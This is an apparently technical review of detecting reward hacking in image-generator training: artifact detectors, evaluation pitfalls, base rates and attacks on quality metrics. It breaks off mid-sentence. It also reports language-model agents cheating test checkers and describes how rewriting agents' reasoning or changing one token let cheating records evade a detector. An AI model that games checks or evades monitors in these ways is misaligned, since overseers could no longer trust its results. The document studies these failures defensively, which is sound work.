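$$LL = y\log p_{\text{yes}} + (1-y)\log(1-p_{\text{yes}})$$

where $y$ is 1 for a malformed image and 0 for a clean one. A malformed image adds −0.22 if $p_{\text{yes}}$ is 0.8 and −2.30 if it is 0.1, so confident mistakes cost the most.

One optimised question includes instructions to look for irregular lighting, badly placed objects and blending errors, and to ignore deliberate artistic styles. It doesn't mention hands, limbs or duplicated objects, so the model has to rely on its training to recognise anomalies of those kinds.

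The ArtifactReward score of an image is

$$R = \frac{1}{1+e^{\log p_{\text{yes}}-\log p_{\text{no}}}} = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

If the model gives "no" a probability of 0.60 and "yes" 0.20, with the rest on other words, the score is 0.75. A detector flags images with low scores.

Using the probabilities instead of the answer is important because these models rarely answer "yes". *ArtifactLens* (Burgess, Abdal and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B without adaptation on five sets of generated images of people. On average, the model found fewer than 1% of the images with malformed bodies. Its probabilities may still rank images well. A $p_{\text{yes}}$ of 0.10 leads to the answer "no", but it is suspicious if clean images usually get 0.02.

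### The test on image pairs

Hong and colleagues collected 202 human-labelled pairs of images, each with one clean and one malformed image for the same prompt. A reward model scores 1 for a pair if it rates the clean image higher, and 0.5 for a tie.

| Reward model | Correct | Tie | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
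| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |

With 202 pairs, the standard error of ArtifactReward's accuracy is about 0.03, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.74 to 0.85. Its lead over ImageReward is about three standard errors if the two models' errors are independent.

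HPS's accuracy is indistinguishable from guessing. Malformed shapes seem not to affect its score in either direction, which would explain why HPS training does nothing to remove them. Aesthetic Score and MANIQA, a no-reference quality metric, are 2.4 and 3.0 standard errors below guessing, so they tended to score the malformed image higher.

Three of the models lose accuracy mainly because they usually give both images the same score. When UnifiedReward or Grounding DINO gave the two images different scores, the clean image scored higher 78% of the time, close to ArtifactReward's 80%, though those pairs may have been the easy ones.

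Neither the paper nor the supplement states whether the 202 test pairs were separate from the images used to tune the question. If they overlapped, the accuracy of 0.80 is probably too high. Choosing the best of many questions selects partly for luck, even though a question of about fifty words cannot memorise 200 images. Among 20 equally good questions with independent errors, the measured accuracy of the best scorer would be too high by about 1.9 standard errors, or 0.05. The errors of similar questions overlap, so the real effect should be smaller. Even an accuracy of 0.75 would be above ImageReward's. The test also leaves out the original question, so it is unclear how much the rewriting helped.

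The accuracy measures ranking within a prompt, but a detector with a single threshold must also compare images across prompts. In four example pairs, ArtifactReward scored the clean images 0.75 to 0.91 and the malformed ones 0.27 to 0.48, so one threshold would separate all eight. HPS scored the malformed image higher in all four pairs. But these pairs were chosen as illustrations, and Hong and colleagues do not report a false-positive rate.

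### False alarms and wrong reasons

The false-positive rate can vary a lot between vision-language models. *SalArt-VQA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 475 generated images with a clearly visible artifact and 356 real photographs, asking whether each image contained such an artifact. The table below shows three of the models, with a calculation for 1,000 images of which 10 are malformed.

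| Model | Artifacts found | Photographs flagged | Malformed images caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4% | 49.7% | 10 of 10 | 492 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83.4% | 6.7% | 8 of 10 | 67 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 0% | 0 or 1 of 10 | 0 |

False-positive rates may be higher than these on generated images. All the clean images in this test were photographs, so a model that answers "yes" whenever an image looks synthetic would do well. Zhang, Sun and colleagues did not ask this question about clean generated images because those might contain other small flaws.

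The four questions about each image included where the artifact was and what was wrong with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all four correctly for only 53.3% of the malformed images, and the next-best model for 33.3%. In one image, a man holding a banana has an extra finger on his left hand. Several models flagged the image, but most pointed to the wrong region and none described the extra finger. A yes/no detector would get credit for flagging this image but might miss the same defect in another.

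Labelled examples can make a model report artifacts much more readily. Burgess and colleagues measured this with F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of artifacts found. On one test set, a single call to Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 0.07 without adaptation and 0.10 with an automatically rewritten question. Adding ten labelled example images before the question raised the score to 0.45, and combining the two methods raised it to 0.55. ArtifactReward rewrites the question but shows no examples, so adding some might improve it, though ten examples would mean processing ten more images per call. The comparison is inexact because F1 depends on the model's answers, not on how its probabilities rank the images.

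The complete ArtifactLens system checks separately for each type of error, such as a missing arm or a distorted face, and zooms in on each person. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, its average F1 was 0.817, and it fell only to 0.744 with 400 labelled training images. But according to the published rates, 65% to 71% of the images in these test sets have artifacts, so a detector that flagged every image would have an F1 of about 0.81. The system's precision and recall averaged 0.755 and 0.906, which suggests that it flags around 60% of the clean images. It would therefore need a stricter threshold to be useful where most images are clean.

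### Adding the detector to training

Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to the training reward of Janus-Pro 1B and 7B. They also included T2I-R1, an existing method that combines HPS, Grounding DINO, ORM and a model that answers questions about images. The table shows realism and aesthetic scores on WISE, judged by GPT-4o. Each cell gives the score without ArtifactReward, then with it.

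| Training reward | Realism, 1B | Aesthetic, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetic, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.452 → 0.576 | 0.612 → 0.547 | 0.475 → 0.661 | 0.653 → 0.582 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 → 0.555 | 0.440 → 0.507 | 0.517 → 0.630 | 0.544 → 0.547 |
| ORM | 0.475 → 0.560 | 0.506 → 0.510 | 0.580 → 0.636 | 0.598 → 0.584 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 → 0.577 | 0.596 → 0.521 | 0.570 → 0.647 | 0.676 → 0.588 |
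| T2I-R1 | 0.495 → 0.558 | 0.568 → 0.520 | 0.593 → 0.645 | 0.673 → 0.600 |

Realism rose in all ten comparisons, by 0.05 to 0.19. The aesthetic score fell by 0.05 to 0.09 in all six comparisons where the reward included HPS. In the other four it rose or barely changed. Hong and colleagues attribute the lower aesthetic scores to less exaggerated colour. This fits the pattern, because HPS is the reward that causes oversaturation. People might not see the change as a loss, since they might prefer the calmer colours.

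The 7B results are also better evidence that reward training can damage realism. Every reward improved the 1B model's realism, but HPS and Grounding DINO each lowered the 7B model's realism when used alone. Realism covers colour as well as structure, so these drops do not prove that the 7B model produced more malformed limbs.

Results on two further benchmarks are mostly consistent with those on WISE. For the 1B model trained on HPS, Hong and colleagues report that adding ArtifactReward raised faithfulness on EvalAlign, a measure of how plausible the image content is, from 0.757 to 0.930. On LLM4LLM, the perception score of the 7B model trained on HPS and Grounding DINO fell slightly, from 0.462 to 0.456. But both benchmarks use fine-tuned multimodal models as judges, which may miss the same flaws as Qwen. Having people count the malformed images would be more convincing. ArtifactReward's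 own score cannot provide this check because the generator has been optimised for it.

### Locating the artifact

A single score for a whole image doesn't show where the faults are. For *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), people marked the regions of 18,000 generated images that looked implausible or did not match the prompt. The researchers trained a transformer on this dataset, RichHF-18K, to predict the marks as a heatmap, and used the heatmaps to repaint faulty regions.

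A heatmap can also reveal small artifacts that pixel averages miss. Suppose a heatmap has the value 1 on an extra finger that covers 0.34% of the image, and 0 elsewhere. Its mean is only 0.0034, which is easy to overlook, but its maximum is 1. One wrongly marked pixel can also produce a high maximum, so the average of the highest 0.3% of values would be a safer anomaly score.

The predicted marks are only moderately accurate. *ImageDoctor* (2025), a successor trained on the same data, reports that the earlier model's artifact heatmaps had a correlation of 0.556 with people's marks, and its heatmaps of mismatches with the prompt only 0.212. The 18,000 images come from Pick-a-Pic, the dataset also used to train PickScore. The marks provide different information from the choices that PickScore learned from, but both models may be unreliable on kinds of images that Pick-a-Pic doesn't include.

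More recent datasets are larger and more specific. *MagicMirror* (2025) contains 343,269 generated images that people labelled by artifact type. For a subset, they also described where each artifact was and what it looked like. HADM (2024), a detector trained on about 33,000 labelled images, draws boxes around malformed body parts.

More labels do not guarantee a better detector. In tests by Burgess and colleagues, HADM scored an F1 of 0.810 on *MagicMirror*'s own test images of people, while the detector trained on *MagicMirror* scored 0.754. They suggest that learning many other types of artifact made the *MagicMirror* detector worse at human anatomy. HADM's score dropped from 0.865 on its own dataset to 0.611 on images from a video generator. Reward optimisation also changes the style of images, so a detector trained on ordinary outputs may be less accurate on the optimised images a developer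 needs to check. There seem to be no published localisation results on deliberately over-optimised images.

### An agent that looks for known collapses

Ba and colleagues used GPT-4o, a vision-language model, to decide how training should proceed. Every 100 steps, it compared new images with an image from the base model and with stored examples of each reward's early collapse. It also received descriptions of these collapses and a list of the rewards still in use. It could let training continue, or remove the reward that seemed responsible and return to an earlier checkpoint. If the remaining rewards were stable, it could also start a second training phase that searches for higher rewards.

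| Step | What the agent found | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Oversaturation, distorted sharpness, vertical stripes | Remove HPS and return to step 100 |
| 300, 400, 500 | No collapse | Continue |
| 600 | Pixelated texture, lost detail | Remove CLIP and return to step 500 |
| 800 | No collapse, little further change | Switch to the second phase with ICT and HP |

Each inspection took about 12 seconds and cost $0.015. Spread over 100 steps, this adds about 2% to the training time.

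GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test samples (standard error about 2 percentage points). Two open models, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and GLM-4.5V, did nearly as well, at 87.5% and 84.0%. This is the most direct published comparison between a vision-language detector and human judgements of reward hacking. But Ba and colleagues do not report how many of the samples were hacked. If 90% were not hacked, a detector that never flagged a sample would agree with the experts 90% of the time.

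The agent also seems to have improved training. With the first phase alone, 7.4% of images scored higher than their baseline image on all four rewards, and 7.2% scored lower on all four. With the agent, these shares were 14.9% and 4.3%. These rewards were also used in training, so the comparison doesn't show that people would prefer the images.

The agent starts with examples of the failures it looks for, which makes detection much easier than finding an unknown exploit. If a reward led the generator to add lettering to its images, none of the stored examples would resemble the result. The agent must also remove one of the known rewards whenever it sees a slight breakdown, and it could remove the wrong one because some failures have more than one possible cause. For example, HPS and HP both cause some oversaturation. Training remained stable for at least three more inspections after the agent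 removed HPS, which is consistent with a correct diagnosis, but no run tested removing a different reward instead.

Ba and colleagues found that each reward's collapse looked much the same under several training methods, but they tested only one generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo. PickScore and CLIP score have produced different signatures in other studies, so a developer should collect new examples for each generator.

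### Looking AI-generated and being an exploit

Detectors that distinguish AI-generated images from photographs are widely available, so it is tempting to use them to find reward hacking. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RealGen*, used two of them as rewards to make the images of FLUX.1-dev more realistic. Forensic-Chat is a vision-language model that looks for visible signs such as greasy skin. Its reward has the same form as ArtifactReward, with $L$ for the model's raw scores for the two words:

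$$R_{\text{semantic}} = \frac{e^{L_{\text{real}}}}{e^{L_{\text{fake}}}+e^{L_{\text{real}}}}$$

OmniAID responds to less visible traces, such as unusual frequencies and noise, and its reward is $1-P(\text{fake})$. A third reward measures how well the image matches the prompt. Training standardises the three rewards within each batch and adds them.

For comparison, Ye and colleagues trained the same generator on PickScore and on HPSv2.1. They evaluated all the models with two detectors not used in any reward, Effort and a prompted GPT-5. GPT-5 also compared generated images with real ones and chose the more realistic of each pair.

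| Training reward | Effort, average "real" score | GPT-5, average "real" score | Wins against real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (FLUX.1-dev) | 14.9 | 43.0 | 12.6% |
| PickScore | 12.8 | 45.2 | 23.0% |
| HPSv2.1 | 11.5 | 39.0 | 19.1% |
| AI-image detectors | 31.7 | 92.8 | 43.4% |

Training on the two detectors in the reward also improved the scores from Effort and GPT-5, which were not in it. The PickScore and HPSv2.1 rows are more relevant to finding exploits. Ye and colleagues describe the images from those rows as leaning towards cartoonish or artistic styles, with oily skin in portraits. Yet Effort's average score fell by only 2 to 3 points, and the images won more often against real ones than the base model's did. AI-image detectors may therefore barely respond to the effects of reward training. The evidence is limited because these are averages and nobody checked how many of the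 images were reward-hacked.

The scores changed so little partly because Effort already classifies the base model's images as AI-generated. A detector that flags every image with a low "real" score would flag most ordinary outputs. Comparing the scores with those of a reference set from the base model would reduce these false alarms, but it would not detect an exploit that leaves the score unchanged.

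Whether an image looks AI-generated is a separate question from whether it exploits a reward model. People can judge whether an image looks AI-generated without knowing anything about rewards. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) measured how accurately 50,444 participants could tell generated images from photographs. A pattern is an exploit only if a particular reward model overvalues it, so greasy skin in a base-model portrait looks AI-generated but need not be an exploit. If a brightness reward led a model to produce a photorealistic white duck for the prompt "black duck", the image would be an exploit but could still fool an AI-image detector.

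"Visible artifact" is a third kind of label, distinct from "AI-generated" and "reward exploit". In tests by Burgess and colleagues, GPT-4o without adaptation scored 0.896 at recognising AI-generated images but only 0.217 at finding malformed people. A malformed hand is also not necessarily a reward exploit. On Hong and colleagues' pairs, HPS did not clearly score malformed images higher, so optimising for HPS may leave such errors in place rather than encourage them.

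AI-image detectors can also give wrong results on images from reward training. Ye and colleagues found that random exploration during reinforcement learning often produced noisy, blurry images, which caused detector errors because such flaws were rare in the detectors' training data. They therefore scored only images from a complete denoising run. High-frequency noise is also characteristic of images that exploit ImageReward, so a detector needs testing on noisy images before a developer relies on it to find them.

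## Testing a detector against known exploits

To test a detector, a developer needs images that people have labelled as hacked or acceptable. No public benchmark of reward-hacked images seems to exist. The closest is Hong and colleagues' set of 202 image pairs, but its labels mark structural artifacts, not reward hacking. For language models, *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven public datasets of reward hacking into a benchmark with 92,761 text entries. Developers of image generators have to build their own test, and the language-model work shows how such a test can mislead.

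### Producing exploits on purpose

The most direct way to get hacked images is to over-optimise deliberately, as Li and colleagues did by setting the reward weight extremely high. The same reward can leave different signatures in different set-ups, so a test should cover several rewards, optimisation methods and generators. Testing five rewards with three methods (reinforcement learning, reward gradients and noise optimisation) on two base models takes 30 runs.

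The test also needs healthy runs, in which training improved the images or did not make them worse. A developer can produce these by stopping early or using a strong KL penalty, then check with human raters that the images are still good. Without healthy runs, a detector that flags every fine-tuned generator would look perfect.

Every run should save images for the same prompts and seeds at regular steps, along with the input noise and reward scores. The interval between saves limits how precisely we can date the onset of an exploit. If images are saved every 100 steps, as in Ba and colleagues' experiment, an exploit first seen at step 200 could have started at any point after step 100.

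Natural exploits are hard to date even with frequent saves, because several flaws can grow slowly at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this for text by planting the exploit themselves. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, with scores from a larger one that judged its answers against a list of criteria. They then added a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise:

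$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained the model on the sum but logged both parts. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations of dataset and feature.

They dated the onset to the first step at which two smoothed measures each exceeded its threshold: the average gap between the biased and clean scores, and the share of high-scoring answers with the planted feature. Any single pair of thresholds would be arbitrary, so they tried twelve pairs. They used the most common onset step as the reference, and the earliest and latest as the ends of an interval around it. The reference onsets ranged from step 68 to step 478, and the intervals were between 4 and 142 steps wide. The widest interval was for an exploit that emerged gradually, so a single onset step would have been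 more precise than the data allowed.

An image version could add a bonus for a thin coloured border or for saturation above a chosen level, both of which a program can measure exactly. Nobody seems to have published such a test. It should include exploits that accompany good images as well as ones that don't, because Wang and colleagues found that features associated with good answers early in training tended to be exploited sooner. Planted exploits still can't replace natural ones, because a border is easy to describe and therefore easy to detect, while real over-optimisation may mix noise, odd colour and repeated objects.

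### Labels without scores

Human raters should not see the reward, the training step or the detector's output, since any of these could influence their judgement. Wang and colleagues followed this rule when they checked their onsets. Five of the researchers independently labelled 120 answers from before, around and after the onset, presented in random order. They labelled each answer as showing no sign of the shortcut, weak signs or a dominant pattern. All five agreed on 85 answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, was 0.897.

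This shows that people can consistently recognise the planted feature when they know what to look for, but not that the answers became worse. For images, raters should therefore judge quality before anyone tells them about possible exploits. They could compare each image with the base model's image for the same prompt, in random order, and only then mark defects such as noise, lettering or oversaturation. The onset would be the first saved step at which most raters prefer the base model's images, provided they still do at the next one.

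Separate labels for quality and defects also resolve awkward cases. If people like a highly saturated image, a detector that flags it has raised a false alarm, even if saturation is the known exploit of that reward.

### Confounds

A detector can score well by recognising an incidental difference between the good and bad images. If a developer stores the good images as PNG files and the hacked ones as JPEGs, a detector that looks for the edges of JPEG's 8 by 8 blocks could reach an AUROC of 1 without detecting any exploit. Duan and colleagues' poisoned images raised a similar problem, because they came from a different generator than most of the clean ones.

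The remedy is to pair each hacked image with an acceptable one that has the same prompt, seed, resolution, number of sampling steps, guidance strength and file format. *HARVE* (2026) does this for text with 1,203 pairs of good and hacked answers. Each hacked answer keeps the length, structure and tone of the good one but introduces one specific flaw. In the professional part of the set, which covers topics such as law and policy, the hacked answers are on average only 1% longer.

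Matching can also isolate what a detector responds to. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) studies how written words in an image affect CLIP, using 2,500 images in six versions: with no overlay, with the same word on every image, with words from a set of 5, with words from a set of 100, with scrambled letters, and with a non-text overlay of the same shape. A detector of painted lettering should flag the words but not the non-text overlays. The paper's method for finding the parts of CLIP that respond to text became unreliable when every image carried the same word, so a test with only one example of each exploit would be too narrow.

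The worst confound is often that fine-tuning changes a generator's images even when it does not harm them, and a detector may learn to recognise those changes. A developer can check this by running the detector on images from the healthy runs. If it flags them as often as hacked images, it is detecting the effects of fine-tuning rather than the exploit. The developer can also train a trivial classifier on information that an exploit cannot affect, such as the words of the prompt or the image dimensions. Its AUROC should be close to 0.5, and a much higher value means that the hacked and normal images in the test set differ in ways unrelated to the exploit.

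### A small encoder against a large judge

These confounds arise in *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), which contains records of AI agents working on command-line tasks. The agent cheated the program that checks the result in 3,632 records and solved the task honestly in 2,352.

Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, used these records to train an encoder with 14 million parameters on a laptop. The encoder turns each record into 128 numbers, which a linear classifier uses to estimate the probability of cheating. They compared this detector with GPT-5.4, a large language model that read each record and gave it a suspicion score. By their rough estimate, the encoder costs about a ten-thousandth as much per record.

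| Detector | Test records | AUROC | Caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small encoder | 690 | 0.947 | 83% |
| Small encoder | 442 | 0.965 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 442 | 0.951 | 71% |

The last two rows are the fair comparison, because both detectors judged the same records. The other 248 records came from agents that were told to cheat but did not succeed. They are hard cases because the agent often discusses the instruction. GPT-5.4 gave them a median suspicion score of 0.94, against 0.05 for ordinary honest records. The encoder also performed worse when the test included them. The equivalent in an image test would be images from healthy fine-tuned generators, and leaving them out would make a detector look better than it is.

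The original cheating records contained the instruction to cheat, and a classifier that only counted words in the first two actions reached an AUROC of about 0.97. Belenky and colleagues therefore used versions in which a language model had rewritten the agents' messages to remove the instruction. They dropped the roughly 34% of rewritten records that still seemed to mention it. They also kept all records of a task in the same data split, so that the encoder was not trained on any test task.

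A confound may remain because a model rewrote the dataset's cheating records, and the encoder could have learned that model's style as well as signs of cheating. The same problem would arise in an image test if only the hacked images were compressed. A fairer test would rewrite the honest records too.

### Thresholds and held-out exploits

The developer should set the threshold using good images only. If it is instead chosen to best separate the good and bad test images, it will be fitted to those exploits, and images from an unknown exploit may score differently. The developer then needs a second set of good images to check the false-positive rate. If the true rate is 1%, a set of 1,000 should produce about 10 false alarms, give or take 3. With only 100 images, a detector with a true rate of 2% has a 13% chance of raising no false alarms.

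The final test should use rewards and generators that the developer did not use to design the detector. One way is to hold out all runs for one reward, develop the detector on the others, test it on the held-out runs, and repeat for every reward. The developer can then do the same for generators. The hardest and most informative test combines a new reward with a new generator.

Quan and colleagues explain that a random split of the data is not enough because it lets a detector exploit recurring templates and formatting, which a new source may not share. They fine-tuned a small language model as a detector, leaving out each of six data sources in turn. Its average AUROC on the omitted sources rose from 0.859 before fine-tuning to 0.895 afterwards, but on one source it fell from 0.869 to 0.729. Performance dropped more when the format changed. After training on multiple-choice questions, the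 detector had an AUROC of 0.999 on other multiple-choice questions but 0.492 on free-form answers, which is no better than guessing.

A detector trained on the noise that DanceGRPO adds to FLUX images might have a near-perfect AUROC on more images from the same run but miss the noise of another generator. Thousands of images from one run are only one example of a collapse, so the number of independent runs matters more than the number of images.

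### What to report

AUROC covers every threshold, including ones nobody would use. On the 442 shared records, Belenky and colleagues' encoder and GPT-5.4 differed by only 0.014 in AUROC but by 20 percentage points in detection rate at a 5% false-positive rate. A report should therefore also give the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 5%, or 1% if people will have to inspect many images.

The detection rate for each exploit matters as much as the overall rate. Suppose a test contains 90 noisy images and 10 with painted lettering. A detector that catches every noisy image but no lettering has an overall detection rate of 90%, although it is useless against lettering. With 50 images per exploit, a detection rate of 90% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal such gaps.

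Pooling can also distort AUROC. As Quan and colleagues point out, a detector can raise its pooled AUROC by ranking the easy bad examples of one source above the easy good examples of another. Their best detector by pooled AUROC scored 0.962, but its average within sources was 0.943. Pooling can also lower a detector's AUROC if its scores are generally higher for some sources than for others. The detector in last place had a pooled AUROC of 0.817 and an average of 0.857 within sources.

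When a detector monitors a training run, the main result is the delay between the start of the exploit and the alarm. If the exploit starts at step 200 and the alarm comes at step 240, the delay is 40 steps. An alarm at step 160 should count as a false alarm, because including it in the average as a delay of −40 would offset a late alarm in another run. Runs with no alarm need a separate count, because they have no delay to include in the average.

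Wang and colleagues tested eight detectors on their six hacked runs. The detectors received the prompts, the answers and usually the biased scores, but never the clean scores. The best was a language-model agent that could compare different training steps and run its own calculations. Its estimates of when the hacking began were off by 120 steps in total, 82 of them in the run with the gradual exploit. Two simpler monitors examined 16 steps of each run separately and missed the hacking in three of the six runs. General-purpose coding agents detected it every time but sometimes misdated its onset badly, in one case putting it at step 158 instead of 460.

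The agents had the complete log, including everything after the onset, whereas a live monitor has only the images produced so far. These errors therefore don't measure how late a live alarm would be. The comparison also covers only hacked runs, so it gives no false-alarm rate for healthy ones. The two models that never learned to exploit the bonus would have made good controls.

The false-alarm rate matters for a live monitor because it checks repeatedly. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, a healthy run with 30 checks has a 26% chance of at least one. Requiring two alarms in a row reduces this to about 0.3% but delays detection by one more interval. But neighbouring checkpoints produce similar images, so their false alarms tend to occur together and the rule helps less.

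### Base rates

Most test sets contain many more hacked images than normal use does, which makes alarms look more reliable than they will be. If a share $\pi$ of images are exploits, the detection rate is $d$ and the false-positive rate is $f$, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

The share of a detector's alarms that are correct depends on how common exploits are among the images tested. With 10 exploits among 1,000 images, a detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% catches 9 and wrongly flags about 50, so only about 15% of its alarms are correct. If 500 of the images are exploits, the same detector catches 450 and wrongly flags 25, so about 95% of its alarms are correct.

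| Share of exploits | Correct alarms at 5% false positives | Correct alarms at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 48% |
| 10% | 67% | 91% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% |

During training, the share of exploits can rise from almost none to almost all, so a flagged image is probably a false alarm early on and probably an exploit later. The share of images flagged in a batch is more informative than any single flag. In a batch of 400 images with no exploits, this detector should flag about 5%, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. If 5% of the images are exploits, it should flag about 9.3%, which is clearly above the normal range. If only 1% are exploits, it should flag about 5.9%, which is within that range. The developer can also estimate the share of exploits by subtracting the false-alarm rate $f$ from the flagged share and dividing by $d-f$, where $d$ is the detection rate.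 This works only if the detection rate measured in the test also applies to the new exploit.

### Attacks on quality metrics and CLIP

All these results assume that nobody is optimising images to pass the detector. A good AUROC guarantees little if somebody is, as Belenky and colleagues' encoder shows. When a language model rewrote the agents' reasoning in neutral terms and left their commands unchanged, 7 of 30 previously detected cheating records escaped detection. In an artificial sequence optimised to look honest, replacing one token raised the estimated probability of cheating from 0.003 to 0.877. If one token can change the score that much, an optimiser probably has many easy ways to lower it.

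In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) found single images that CLIP matched strongly to many different prompts, although people found the images unrecognisable or unrelated to the prompts. One of their search methods used only CLIP's scores, not its weights. Keeping a detector's weights secret therefore does not protect it if the optimiser can query it.

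CLIP's susceptibility to text in images is an older weakness that persists. *Scendi Score* (2024) describes how misleading text placed over an image changes CLIP's classification, and the 2026 work on CLIP's typographic circuits still explores ways to suppress the effect.

*FoCLIP* (2025) altered images to raise their CLIP scores by an average of 27.3% while preserving their visual quality. Converting the images to greyscale cut the scores of the altered images by 63.2% and those of the originals by only 8.5%, and the paper's detector, based on this difference, was at best 91% accurate. This is a fragility test with greyscale as the change. It depends on the attacker not anticipating it, because an attacker could also optimise images to keep their scores in greyscale.

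No-reference quality metrics have the same problem. *Can No-Reference Quality-Assessment Methods Serve as Perceptual Losses for Super-Resolution?* (2024) trained image-enlarging networks to score well on such metrics. The scores improved, but the resulting artifacts cancelled out the benefit. *Augmenting Perceptual Super-Resolution via Image Quality Predictors* (2025) also reports artifacts, and explains that they arise because gradient descent on the score of a neural network metric works much like a search for adversarial examples. *Beyond Ground-Truth* (2026) describes the same failure in image restoration.

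*Evaluation of Visual Processing Should Be Human-Centered, Not Metric-Centered* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary sharpening, or a different way of shrinking an image, can raise the scores of three learned metrics (MUSIQ, MANIQA and CLIP-IQA) without any optimiser. Over-sharpened images often score higher although people find them unpleasant. Over-sharpening is also a known result of reward optimisation, so a detector that uses one of these metrics might pass hacked images more easily than good ones.

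### When the detector joins the objective

Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, tested two ways of using detectors when training an image model. They trained FLUX.2-dev on a preference reward together with checks that the image follows the prompt. They examined 205 failures and found two recurring exploits: unrequested garbled text, and photorealism where the prompt specified another style.

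They then built a detector for each exploit by asking a vision-language model questions. The model can detect garbled text from a single image. To detect the change of style, it compares the image with one that the frozen base model generated for the same prompt. It does this in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second image.

One version of the training added a reward for passing the detectors. The other used them as a veto on the preference reward. With $z$ for an image's preference reward relative to the batch average, and $v=1$ if a detector flags the image and 0 otherwise, the new reward is

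$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

A flagged image with $z=1.5$ gets 0, and one with $z=-0.4$ keeps −0.4. An unflagged image's reward does not change.

The table shows how often Gemini 3.5 Flash, a multimodal language model, preferred the trained model's images to the base model's. Arena is a preference model that Ban and colleagues trained on about 5 million human votes.

| Use of the detectors | Arena | PickScore |
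|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| Veto | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| Added reward | 52.6% | 41.9% |

Adding the detectors to the reward did much worse than using them as a veto, and with PickScore it made the generator worse than the base model. The gaps between the two methods were similar with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Ban and colleagues argue that an added reward lets the generator gain just by satisfying the detectors. The results fit this explanation, but win rates don't measure whether exploits got past the detectors. The extra reward also reduces the relative weight of the other rewards, which could explain part of the difference. Each result comes from a single random seed.

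Training with the veto still favours exploits that the detector misses, because an exploit with $z=1.5$ gets 0 if the detector catches it and 1.5 if it doesn't. The veto only removes the reward for images that pass the detector but have no other merit. It did not improve the overall win rate compared with using no detectors, but it did change the reasons for winning, since clean text accounted for 9% of the wins instead of 3%.

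Selecting images by reward creates the same pressure without any training. Suppose 10% of a generator's images are exploits, and a detector catches 90% of them with a false-positive rate of 5%. Only about 1.2% of the images that pass are exploits. But if a developer generates 100 images, discards the flagged ones and keeps the one with the highest reward, the result can be much worse. If exploits always score higher than ordinary images and the misses are independent, the kept image is an exploit 63% of the time, which is the chance that at least one exploit passes. A detector that works well on random images can therefore fail when the developer picks the highest-reward image from those that pass.

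### Keeping, combining and refreshing detectors

The simplest protection is to keep at least one detector out of training and selection, including the choice between checkpoints. That detector may still share weaknesses with the training reward. *FoCLIP*'s images might fool another detector that uses CLIP, and *SEGA* (2025) presents an attack that transfers between no-reference quality metrics. The reserved detector should therefore use different information from the training reward, such as pixel statistics if the reward uses CLIP.

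Combining different kinds of detector makes them harder to exploit. The 2024 super-resolution study reduced the artifacts by combining a no-reference metric with LPIPS, which compares the output with a real image. If two detectors each miss 10% of exploits and their misses are independent, 1% of exploits get past both. But if each has a false-positive rate of 5%, flagging an image when either detector does can raise the rate to almost 10%.

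Detectors often miss the same cases, which reduces the gain from combining them. Belenky and colleagues trained a second encoder that read only the agents' commands and their output, without the reasoning. On a sample of 500 records, adding it raised the detection rate from 85.6% to 89.8%, but it also wrongly flagged 43 of 333 honest records that the main encoder had passed. A developer should therefore compare the combined detector with the single one at the same false-positive rate.

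Another option is to refresh the detectors as the generator changes. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) trains the reward model alongside the generator, so that the generator cannot keep exploiting a fixed target. The method matched the benchmark scores of Flow-GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and won 70% of comparisons on image quality when PickScore was the reward. This supports refreshing a reward model during training, but some biases of the original rewards remained. Refreshing a detector also requires new labelled exploits and a new threshold each time. The old exploits should stay in the test set, since a detector retrained on new exploits may become worse at catching old ones.

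Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee. Shumitskaya, Pautov and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic BIQA*, warn that defences without one may fail against attackers who adapt to them. Their method uses median smoothing, which scores many noisy copies of an image and takes the median. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and an attacker changes the image by a total distance of at most $\epsilon$, the new median must lie between two percentiles of the original scores:

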